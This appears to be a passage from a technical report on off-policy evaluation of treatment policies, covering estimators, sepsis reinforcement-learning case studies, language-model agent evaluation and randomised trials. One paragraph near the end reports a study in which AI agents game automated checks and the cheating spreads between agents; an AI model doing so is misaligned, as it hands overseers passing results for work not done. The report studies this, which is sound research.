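Another approach is to learn from the records how patients respond to treatment, then calculate what the new policy would achieve. One way is to build a simulator that predicts the next situation and the reward after each action, and run the new policy inside it. This gives steadier estimates than importance sampling because it uses no large weights. But the simulator's errors cause bias, which Jiang and Li describe as hard to measure from the data. Small errors can also build up over a long trajectory. Suppose patients have a 10% chance of deteriorating each day, but the simulator uses 9%. After ten days, 35% of real patients will have avoided deterioration, compared with 39% in the simulator.

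Fitted Q-evaluation avoids simulating every step. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), who introduced it in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, estimate a function Q(s, a), the total future reward if someone takes action a in situation s and follows the target policy from then on. The method works like this:

1. Start with an arbitrary Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, add the reward to the current Q for the next situation, using the action the target policy would choose there.
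3. Fit a new Q that predicts these totals from the recorded situations and actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Average Q over the patients' starting situations, using the target policy's first action.

Suppose a treatment lasts two days, and doctors toss a coin each day to choose between A and B. A hospital wants to know what the recovery rate would be if everyone received B on both days. Of 1,000 patients, 500 receive B on day 1. By day 2, 300 of these are stable and 200 are unstable. Among all the patients who receive B on day 2, 90% of the stable ones and 50% of the unstable ones recover.

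The first round of fitting estimates these two recovery rates. In the second round, each of the 500 patients who received B on day 1 gets a predicted value of 0.9 or 0.5, depending on their condition on day 2, even if they then received A. The estimated value is (300 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.5) / 500, or 74%. Importance sampling would have used only the roughly 250 patients who received B on both days. This advantage grows with the length of the treatment, because fitted Q-evaluation can combine parts of different records, so no single record has to match the new policy from start to finish.

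This works only if the recorded situation contains everything from the past that affects the future. Suppose B works less well on the second day for patients who have already had it. If the record describes patients only as "stable" or "unstable", the estimate will be wrong. The fitted function also has to be flexible enough to match the real pattern, but not so flexible that it fits noise.

### The doubly robust estimator

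Importance sampling relies on a model of how doctors choose treatments, while a simulator or fitted Q-evaluation relies on a model of what happens afterwards. A doubly robust estimator uses both kinds of model and is right if either one is right. For a single decision, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give this formula:

estimated value = average over all patients of [predicted reward under the new policy + weight × (actual reward − predicted reward for the recorded action)]

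The first term is the outcome model's prediction. The second corrects it, using patients who received the treatment that the new policy would give. Suppose the outcome model predicts that 70% of patients will recover on drug B, but the true figure is 80%. If the weights are right, each B patient counts ten times. Ten more of the 100 B patients recovered than predicted, so the correction is (10 × 10) / 1,000, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 80%.

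Now suppose the outcome model is right, but a faulty model of the doctors' choices puts the chance of receiving B at 20% instead of 10%. The weights are then 5 instead of 10, and ordinary importance sampling gives 40%. The doubly robust estimate is still 80%, because the B patients recovered exactly as often as the outcome model predicted, so the wrong weight multiplies an average error of zero.

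| Outcome model for B | Model of doctors' choices | Outcome model alone | Importance sampling alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80%) | Right (10% get B) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong (70%) | Right (10% get B) | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Right (80%) | Wrong (20% get B) | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong (70%) | Wrong (20% get B) | 70% | 40% | 75% |

Dudík and colleagues proved that the bias is the average product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either error is zero. In the last row, the outcome model is 10 points too low and the weights are half what they should be, so the bias is 0.5 × −10 = −5 points. When both models are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than the outcome model's estimate alone. For example, if the faulty model of the doctors' choices put the chance of receiving B at 2.5%, each B patient would have a weight of 40, and the doubly robust estimate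 would be 110%.

The method also reduces variance, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors, not the whole reward. In the case where 110 patients happened to receive B and 88 recovered, ordinary importance sampling gave 88%. The doubly robust estimate is 81%, even with the outcome model that wrongly predicts 70%.

To test the method, Dudík and colleagues used nine public data sets in which every case has a known label. They picked a label at random for each case and revealed only whether it was correct. The policy being valued was a classifier, and its value was its accuracy, since choosing a label does not change the case. Because they knew every label, they could check each estimate against the classifier's true accuracy. Estimates from the outcome model alone were badly biased. Importance sampling and the doubly robust method were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates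 had smaller errors.

Jiang and Li extended the formula to sequences by working backwards from the last decision:

estimate from step t = V̂(sₜ) + weightₜ × [rₜ + estimate from step t+1 − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Q̂ is an estimate of Q, perhaps from fitted Q-evaluation, and V̂ is its average over the actions the target policy would choose. To keep the estimate of the target policy's value unbiased, researchers should fit Q̂ on different records from those used for the corrections. They can split the records in two, fit Q̂ on each half, use the other half to correct its predictions, and average the two results.

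Long sequences remain a problem even with a perfect Q̂. The same treatment can leave one patient stable and another unstable by chance, and the multiplied weights magnify this randomness. Jiang and Li proved that, without extra assumptions about the environment, no unbiased method can have lower variance than their estimator with a perfect Q̂. Thomas and Brunskill therefore accept some bias. They use weighted importance sampling inside the doubly robust formula, and their MAGIC method blends the result with the estimate from a learned simulator.

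### Choosing among the methods

No method is best in every setting. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, where they could find the true value by running the target policy 10,000 times. They counted how often each method's error was within 10% of the best method's error. A version of MAGIC that used fitted Q-evaluation met this standard most often, but in only 30% of the tests. Fitted Q-evaluation alone met it in 23.7%, and the best form of importance sampling in 4.7%.

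Learned simulators did well in small environments with plenty of data but were among the worst methods in complex ones. Doubly robust methods sometimes did worse than a simple outcome model, especially when the researchers had to estimate the behaviour policy from few records. In the hardest environment, a racing game with 1,000 steps, none of the methods based only on an outcome model was convincingly better than averaging the rewards in the old records.

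The difference between the two policies can affect the accuracy of the estimates even more than the number of decisions does. In one comparison, increasing the number of decisions made the estimates ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them 100 times less accurate.

The study does not include newer methods, but choosing among estimates is still difficult because a hospital cannot run the new policy 10,000 times to see which one is closest. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends reporting several estimates, with their uncertainty, the effective sample size and a comparison with simple clinical rules. Disagreement among the estimates means that at least one is wrong, but even estimates that agree may share a false assumption.

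### What the records must contain

The infection example needed some untreated patients of every kind. More generally, the old policy must sometimes take each action that the new policy might take in the same situation, a condition called overlap. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are severely ill, doctors give everyone drug A, and a new policy would give B to the severely ill. If 70% of the other 950 recover, ordinary importance sampling gives 66.5%, as if none of the severely ill would recover on B. The weighted version gives 70%, as if they would recover as often as everyone else. The effective sample size of 950 looks adequate, but the records contain no information about B. The true value could be anywhere between 66.5% and 71.5%, a range that is narrow only because the new policy changes treatment for so few patients.

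Importance sampling also requires the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. A website that selects advertisements can record these, but doctors do not record how likely they were to choose each drug. Researchers have to estimate those probabilities, and small errors multiply across decisions. If a model puts the probability of each recorded choice at 56% instead of 50%, a record with 15 decisions gets less than a fifth of its proper weight. In a simple navigation task with 15 steps, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that an average error of only 0.06 in these probabilities could put the estimated value off by more than 50%. A model of the doctors' choices therefore has to be well calibrated, even if it correctly predicts the most likely choice.

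An action must also have the same effect under the new policy as it had in the records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this assumption "reward consistency". It can fail when patients compete for the same staff. If 100 patients do well with daily visits from a nurse, a policy of daily visits for 1,000 patients may not work as well unless the hospital hires more nurses.

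Even a perfect estimate of the total reward is of little use if the reward leaves out something important. Drug B's recovery rate is 10 points higher than drug A's, but suppose B also causes lasting kidney damage in 15% of patients and A never does. B is then the worse choice for anyone who considers the damage more than two-thirds as bad as failing to recover. An evaluation that rewards only recovery will still favour B. The 2019 guidelines by Gottesman and colleagues describe a system rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets, which may cause long-term harm by giving too much of a drug that raises blood pressure. Zhao notes that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage doctors to send patients home too early, and recommends checking whether the preferred policy changes when the reward does.

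### When doctors give drug B to healthier patients

In the original drug example, patients were assigned B at random. Suppose instead that doctors tend to give B to patients with mild illness. The overall recovery rates are the same as before, but B is now no better than A for mild illness and worse for severe illness.

| | Mild illness | Severe illness | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered on A | 405 of 450 (90%) | 225 of 450 (50%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
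| Recovered on B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

If the records include severity, importance sampling can correct for the doctors' choices. The 80 mildly ill patients who received B represent all 530 with a mild illness, so each counts 6.625 times. The 20 severely ill patients who received B represent all 470 with a severe illness, so each counts 23.5 times. The estimated value of "always B" is (72 × 6.625 + 8 × 23.5) / 1,000, or 66.5%, compared with 71.2% for "always A". The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size from 100 to 69, and the 95% confidence interval for "always B" runs from about 56% to 77%. B no longer looks better, but the interval is too wide to conclude that A is.

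If the doctors judged severity by eye and never wrote it down, each B patient counts ten times and the estimate is 80%. An outcome model trained on the same records also predicts that 80% of patients will recover on B. The doubly robust estimate, which combines the two, is also 80%. It protects against a mistake in one model, but here both models describe the records correctly, and the error comes from the missing severity data.

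The infection example also depended on having records of everything that affects both treatment and outcome, a condition that *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "no unmeasured confounder". In a sequence of decisions, this condition must hold at each one, but doctors may keep reacting to things that nobody records, such as how a patient looks that morning. More records of the same kind would not correct the resulting error. With a million patients, the incorrect estimate would still be 80%, but its confidence interval would be much narrower.

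Researchers can instead calculate how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of sensitivity analysis, in which researchers set a limit on the influence and report a range of possible values. Suppose they think that the 900 patients who received A might have recovered on B up to 15 percentage points less often than the 100 who received B. The value of "always B" then lies between 66.5% and 80%. Under the doctors' own policy, 71% of the 1,000 patients recovered. Giving everyone B would therefore be an improvement only if the gap is smaller than 10 points, and people who know how the doctors chose can judge whether that is plausible.

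## How far can off-policy estimates be trusted, and what needs a live trial?

Off-policy estimates can help researchers decide which treatment policies deserve a trial, but they aren't reliable enough to replace one. Much of the evidence comes from sepsis, where researchers have repeatedly used old hospital records both to learn treatment policies and to estimate how well they would work. The new policies often come out ahead of the doctors' decisions in these estimates. But the estimates can change with the choice of estimator, and they can be wrong when doctors chose treatments for reasons that nobody recorded. They also describe what would happen if doctors followed the policy exactly, which doctors may not do.

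### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat low blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). The best doses are uncertain, and practice varies widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to develop a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors.

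The researchers started with 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital. For every four-hour period, the system places a patient in one of 750 states, based on measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, and then chooses among 25 dose combinations. The researchers used the records to estimate how patients moved between states after each combination, and calculated the policy with the best expected survival at 90 days. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

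The researchers built 500 versions of the AI policy, chose the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave the AI policy a value of 84.5 and the doctors' policy 56.9. In the test hospitals, the AI policy would have given less fluid than the doctors did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

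Testing on separate hospitals guards against choosing a version that did well by luck, but not against a bias that all the hospitals share, such as giving more drugs to sicker patients. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI's recommendations. This adds little support for the AI's policy, because the same kind of plot can make a policy that chooses doses at random look good.

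The estimated gain is so large that it is more likely to reflect an error in the estimate than a real improvement of that size. With rewards of +100 and −100, an average of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients would die under the AI policy, or fewer if later rewards are discounted. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died before discharge, so the policy would have to prevent more than half of these deaths just by changing the doses of two familiar treatments. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed.

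### The patients behind the estimate

In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Russell Jeter and colleagues found that weighted importance sampling usually gave a policy of using no drugs a higher value than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimate for the no-drug policy counts only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy doesn't benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

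The reply shows that the AI policy isn't simply a recommendation to withhold drugs. But the estimate for the AI policy also relies on patients whose treatment happened to match it. Doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid only about 36% of the time. If each four-hour period were independent, about one patient in 600,000 would match for 13 periods in a row. The periods are not independent, because a stable patient who needs little treatment may match throughout, while a patient whose condition keeps changing probably won't. The estimate may therefore depend heavily on a small and unusual group.

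Jeter and colleagues used only 5,366 patients and a model of their own, so their results don't show exactly how the original system would behave. They also asked for evidence that the AI Clinician's model of how patients progress fitted the data. In reply, its developers simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' usual treatment. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. This close match tests the model only on the choices doctors usually made. It could still be wrong about treatments they rarely chose, and the value of a new policy can depend on those.

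### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

In a 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to data from 19,275 sepsis patients. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records contained no comparable patients who went untreated, so they provided no evidence that leaving such patients untreated would be worse.

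Rare treatments can also look good by chance. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, report that Jeter and colleagues raised this concern about severely ill patients, for whom the usual treatments have consistently poor results. Suppose doctors have tried ten rare treatments on five patients each, and every treatment gives a 50% chance of survival. There is an 87% chance that at least one treatment will have four or five survivors. An algorithm that doesn't account for the small samples will rank that treatment above a common one with the same true survival rate.

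The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this by allowing only treatments that doctors used relatively often. Even so, in 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less.

A learned policy can also depend on arbitrary details. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 states, then repeated the grouping from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* reports a similar problem with a more complex algorithm, whose sepsis recommendations changed with the input measurements, the length of each time period, the reward and the random seed.

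The estimated value of a policy was no more stable. Gottesman and colleagues split their data at random 50 times and compared several estimators. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A learned simulator gave steadier values, but they were far too high. Because the study discounted later rewards, the doctors' policy had a value of about 30, and a value of 50 would mean that nobody died. The simulator also produced a value of 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long.

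The weighted doubly robust estimator made the learned policy look better than the doctors' treatment. But that estimator uses the simulator's predictions, so its estimates can be too high when those predictions are too optimistic. The apparent advantage disappeared with weighted per-decision importance sampling, which doesn't use the simulator.

### Reasons missing from the records

Doctors lower a patient's vasopressor dose when the patient recovers, but also when they stop trying to prolong life and focus on comfort. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that historical intensive-care data have no label that separates the two. Among patients who die in intensive care, the reported rate of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment varies by place from 0% to 84%.

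If an evaluation treats these cases alike, the deaths that follow withdrawal can make low doses look harmful. A policy that recommends higher doses, as the AI Clinician does, may then look better than it is. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but later acknowledged that some end-of-life patients probably remained in the data.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates a learned policy for choosing drugs to prevent blood clots in stroke care, using a registry of 129,000 patients. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the records, so the study relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation. The policy had an estimated advantage over the doctors of 0.0069 (95% confidence interval 0.0001 to 0.014). Adding an intermediate outcome to the reward raised the estimate to 0.0101 and made the result look far more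 certain (p = 0.0002).

The same change raised the E-value from 4.7 to 18.4. An E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result, so a high one is normally reassuring. As its title indicates, the study attributes the apparent improvement to confounding, though someone following standard practice could have taken these results as strong evidence for the new policy. So a small p-value and a high E-value are not enough to show that a policy would help patients.

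### A safety test of the AI Clinician

Some mistakes are obvious enough to look for directly. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a team that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four unsafe decisions:

- giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
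- giving no fluids to a patient with low blood pressure who probably has too little fluid in the circulation
- giving the maximum amount of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated too much

The original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than doctors in three of the four scenarios, and there was no significant difference in the fourth, withholding fluids. The researchers then trained a new version with a penalty for each unsafe decision. The table gives the number of unsafe decisions at 984,269 points in the records and off-policy estimates of each policy's value.

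| Who chooses the doses | Unsafe decisions | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) | 90 |

The retrained version made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors. This is useful evidence that a penalty can reduce known errors, though the researchers tested it on the same four scenarios they had trained it to avoid. Some of the doctors' decisions that were counted as unsafe may have been reasonable. For example, a doctor may tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who is otherwise well, or raise the blood pressure of a patient with a brain haemorrhage.

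The estimated values are much harder to believe. If the study kept the original reward scale, a value of 99.5 means almost every patient would survive, and a value of zero means half of the doctors' patients died. Yet 90-day mortality in the original study's patients from the same database was only 18.9%. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether avoiding the four decisions improved patients' outcomes, because doing so would have raised the same off-policy evaluation problems.

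### Random policies and conflicting estimates

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. They compared reinforcement learning with simple alternatives, including choosing treatments at random and copying what doctors did. The results varied greatly with the estimator and the reward, and in some cases the random policy had a higher estimated value than the learned one. Either those learned policies were very bad or the estimates were wrong, and both would leave a hospital with no good reason to adopt a policy on such evidence.

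Luo and colleagues also found that many earlier studies had left out these simple comparisons. When preparing the data, they removed a standard input, the amount of fluid given during the current four-hour period, because it would give the system part of the treatment decision it is supposed to make.

*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) shows how two estimators can lead to different conclusions from the same records. It estimates the value of always giving intravenous fluids to sepsis patients and of never giving them. The outcome is a measure of organ failure, so lower values are better. The paper compares LURE, an estimator that accounts for treatments the records don't show, with another estimator, DRL.

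| Policy | DRL estimate (95% confidence interval) | LURE estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluids | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
| Never give fluids | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

DRL barely distinguishes the two policies, while LURE strongly favours giving fluids. LURE's narrower intervals don't prove it is right, since its assumptions could be false.

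The records may also contain too little information about the effects of different doses. Park and colleagues trained 81 models to predict how severely ill 33,779 sepsis patients would be up to 18 hours later. Models that received the doctors' future doses predicted little better than models that didn't. Replacing the true doses with doses from other points in the data also made little difference.

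This may be because doctors mostly choose doses within a range where the exact amount matters little. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead have failed to learn a real effect. But if doses have such a small measurable effect over 18 hours, it is harder to believe that changing them would prevent more than half of all deaths.

A good average can also hide poor advice for the patients who most need a better decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested another sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. Weighted importance sampling gave the AI policy a value 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients for whom the suitable treatments varied widely, the AI policy's value was 1.43 points lower than the doctors' (from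 4.21 lower to 1.83 higher). The second interval includes zero, so the AI may not have been worse for these patients, but its advantage was smaller than for the others.

### Language-model agents

Researchers now also use off-policy evaluation on sepsis policies built from language models. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) keeps the policies close to doctors' recorded choices and caps the importance weights. This is feasible because the treatments come from a short list. An agent that browses websites or writes code has no such list, since each of its actions is a piece of text.

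A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model gives each token in a 200-token text a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the importance weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. Importance sampling also treats searches for "cheap red shoes" and "red shoes cheap" as different actions, even though they may lead to the same page.

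In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on four sets of tasks, including online shopping and simulated household chores. The weights spanned about 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so one record could outweigh all the others combined.

They propose ADWM, a learned simulator (or world model) for language-model agents. It works like this:

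1. The agent reads a simulated observation, such as a web page, and chooses an action.
2. The world model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a compressed version of the next observation.
3. A separate part of the system predicts the reward.
4. The process repeats until the task ends, and the researchers average the total reward over many simulated tasks.

The world model generates each observation as a whole instead of token by token, so an early wrong word can't distort the rest of it. Errors can still carry over from one observation to the next.

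Liu and colleagues tested whether ADWM could rank agents of different quality that it had not seen in training. They usually took one agent and made weaker versions by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones. They then ran the agents and measured the rank correlation between the estimated and actual results, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. Over six comparisons, ADWM's rank correlation averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for weighted importance sampling, 0.10 for fitted Q-evaluation and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator.

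ADWM is promising, but the test was fairly easy, because telling an agent from a version that acts at random half the time is simpler than choosing between two good agents. Five of the comparisons ranked only five versions each, and the 95% confidence interval for one of these rank correlations ran from −0.91 to 1. Like AUC, a rank correlation depends only on order, so the estimated success rates could be far off.

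ADWM also steers its simulated observations towards situations in which the new agent's later actions would be likely. This improved the rankings, but it could bias estimates of an agent's success rate, because a real web page doesn't change according to what an agent is likely to do next.

For single answers, *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares answers by meaning instead of using probabilities. The method applies when people have rated an old model's answers but not a new model's. Other language models score both sets, and the human ratings are used to correct those scores. The correction gives more weight to old answers that resemble the new ones, using optimal transport, a mathematical method that matches two distributions while keeping the total distance between matched items as small as possible.

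Suppose the scoring models overrate long answers by 10 percentage points but score short ones correctly. If 20% of the old model's answers are long, the average error is 2 points. If 80% of the new model's answers are long, its score needs a correction of 8 points. Optimal transport gives the old model's long answers more weight, so the correction moves from 2 points towards 8.

Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer a model's answers to its opponents' answers. The table shows the average error in percentage points when a weighted combination of small language models provided the scores.

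| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Correction without new weights | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Optimal transport | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

Optimal transport had the lowest average error in every column, though its results for Claude varied a lot between repetitions. An error of 10 points is still too large for choosing between two models of similar quality. The method also requires answers from the new model. Collecting these is usually safe when the model only writes text, but an agent has to act to produce a comparable record. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-step tasks to future work.

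### How doctors use the advice

An off-policy estimate for a medical system usually assumes that every patient receives the recommended treatment, but a doctor reads the recommendation and may accept, change or ignore it. The treatment patients receive therefore depends on both the doctor and the system, and records from before the system was introduced can't show how doctors will respond to its recommendations.

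Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with 228 critical care physicians in the United States between October and December 2025. Each doctor made treatment decisions for up to six complex sepsis cases described in writing. The doctors were randomly shown one recommended treatment, several options to consider, or several options to avoid. Each doctor received no advice on one randomly chosen case. Five sepsis experts had already rated all the possible decisions.

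| Advice | Optimal decisions by doctors | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did at least as well as doctors without advice, and possibly better (p = 0.077), although someone who evaluated only the recommended treatments would expect the advice to make doctors' decisions much worse. When the recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a nearby dose that the experts rated more highly. Some said the advice had made them reconsider the case.

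More cautious advice, which listed treatments to avoid, didn't protect doctors from the system's errors. When the list wrongly included good treatments, doctors chose the listed treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

None of the three kinds of advice led to a statistically significant improvement over no advice. The experiment measured agreement with experts instead of patients' survival, and doctors at a busy bedside may behave differently from doctors reading a case description. The experiment still shows why evaluating the system alone can't predict the effect of using it.

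### Randomising doctors

In a live trial, researchers randomly assign access to the system, which balances unrecorded differences between the groups on average, such as how ill patients look. If the group with access does better by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the system and everything it led people to do, without needing to know why doctors made each decision.

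Randomising individual patients often doesn't work well when the system advises doctors. As with holdout sets, doctors may apply what they learn from the system to patients in the control group. Alerts can also leave nurses less time for patients without alerts. Both effects distort the comparison between the groups. A cluster-randomised trial instead randomises whole groups of patients, such as all those of one doctor, ward or hospital. Randomising by ward or hospital is better than randomising by doctor when doctors share patients or discuss the advice with colleagues.

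The disadvantage is that patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The required number of patients increases by this factor:

1 + (patients per doctor − 1) × correlation between patients of the same doctor

With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 20% to 18%, researchers would need about 12,000 patients if they randomised patients individually, but about 24,000 patients and 480 doctors if they randomised doctors.

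Having many patients doesn't make up for having few clusters. If a trial has only four wards, the two best-run wards have a one-in-three chance of ending up in the same group.

Randomisation can also improve off-policy evaluation. Where doctors consider two doses equally reasonable, and patients agree to take part, a hospital can choose between them at random and record the probability of each choice. Researchers can then use those records to evaluate any policy that chooses between the two doses, without guessing what influenced the doctors. This doesn't help with treatments that doctors consider too dangerous to try, or show how doctors will respond to a system's advice.

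### Changes in treatment and changes in survival

A randomised trial can still mislead if it measures only what doctors do. In the randomised study of Epic's sepsis alerts in Cleveland, patients received antibiotics sooner, but faster treatment doesn't by itself show that more patients survived. Festor and colleagues cite a multicentre randomised trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, published in 2021, that suggested possible harm in some settings. An alert that looks harmless may therefore need a trial too.

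Improvements in a patient's measurements can also be misleading. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues note that randomised trials of different blood-pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality. They also cite evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can lead to worse survival later. This is a good reason both to base the reward on survival, as the AI Clinician does, and to measure survival in a trial.

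The AI Clinician's developers have said from the start that it needs prospective trials and isn't ready for clinical use, but such trials are hard to justify and carry out. In 2024, Park and colleagues called it an open question whether policies learned from public records could improve care, partly because testing them on patients raises ethical concerns. In 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that existing evaluations had either studied a system's recommendations in isolation or measured whether doctors accepted them, regardless of their quality. Neither kind of evaluation shows whether patients live longer.

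### The cost of waiting for a trial

Trials are slow. If 20 hospitals each treated 50 eligible patients a month, enrolling the 24,000 patients in the example would take two years, plus time for planning and follow-up. The developers may have replaced the system by then. Komorowski and colleagues point out that even a small percentage reduction in sepsis deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide, so patients would also die if an effective system were delayed.

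This argument is strongest when there is already good reason to think the system works, but off-policy estimates for sepsis policies are too unstable to give us that reason. Using a policy immediately could harm as many people as waiting, especially if it recommends too little treatment for the sickest patients. Developers can also keep updating the system during a trial, as long as hospitals keep a randomised control group. The trial then tests the whole programme of using and updating the system, so its result is the average effect of all the versions, and a harmful update could be hard to see among better ones.

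Rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose a system causes a fatal error in one patient in 10,000. If 12,000 patients are treated with the system, the chance that no such error will occur is about 30%. Even if one does, researchers may not recognise it among the 2,000 or more deaths they would expect anyway. Off-policy evaluation is usually worse at finding rare harms, because few records closely match the new policy. Scenario tests like those of Festor and colleagues can find a dangerous recommendation before it harms anyone, but only in scenarios the researchers think to test.

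Researchers can reduce live testing by using old records to narrow the choice of policies. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking language-model agents offline, then spending a small budget on running the best ones and those that are hardest to tell apart. A hospital could likewise reject policies that give dangerous advice in known scenarios or look good under only one estimator, and test the rest in a trial. This screening might reject a good policy if estimates from the old records are too low, but it would expose far fewer patients to bad ones.

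## What should an evaluation of an AI agent measure instead?

An evaluation of an AI agent should determine whether people do better with it than without it. Evaluators can use a live trial, a simulation or old records, but they first have to decide what to compare and how much each result matters. The main quantity to report is the value of the agent's policy minus the value of what people would otherwise have done.

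### Decisions to make before the test

Suppose an online shop is considering an agent that handles refund requests. The agent can pay a refund, refuse it or pass the request to a member of staff. Before testing the agent, the shop has to specify:

- the tasks the agent will face
- the comparator, meaning what the shop would do without the agent
- the time horizon, meaning how long the shop will go on counting the effects of each decision
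- the value of each possible outcome

The test requests should resemble the ones customers will send, because a different set of tasks can change which agent scores best. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that write code, has larger tasks and stricter grading than version 1.1. Of the eight models Cognition compared, SWE-2 ranked third on version 1.1 with 50.0% and sixth on version 2.0 with 23.9%.

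If the shop plans to use a team of agents, it should also test them as a team, because cheating can spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test this. Cheating meant passing an automated check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had worked. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

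The comparator could be doing nothing, current practice, or a person who uses the AI as a tool. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a set of recommended measures for health care agents from the Coalition for Health AI, cites a study in which AI-assisted emergency triage gave 89.3% of patients the right priority, compared with 74.7% for traditional triage. Without the figure for traditional triage, readers couldn't tell whether 89.3% was good. If the shop's staff already use AI to draft their replies, the fair comparison is with staff who have that help.

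In hospitals, a doctor or nurse usually supervises the agent. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people who develop, study or use health care AI and found that agents currently work under near-total human oversight. An evaluation should therefore treat the agent and its supervisor together as the policy being tested.

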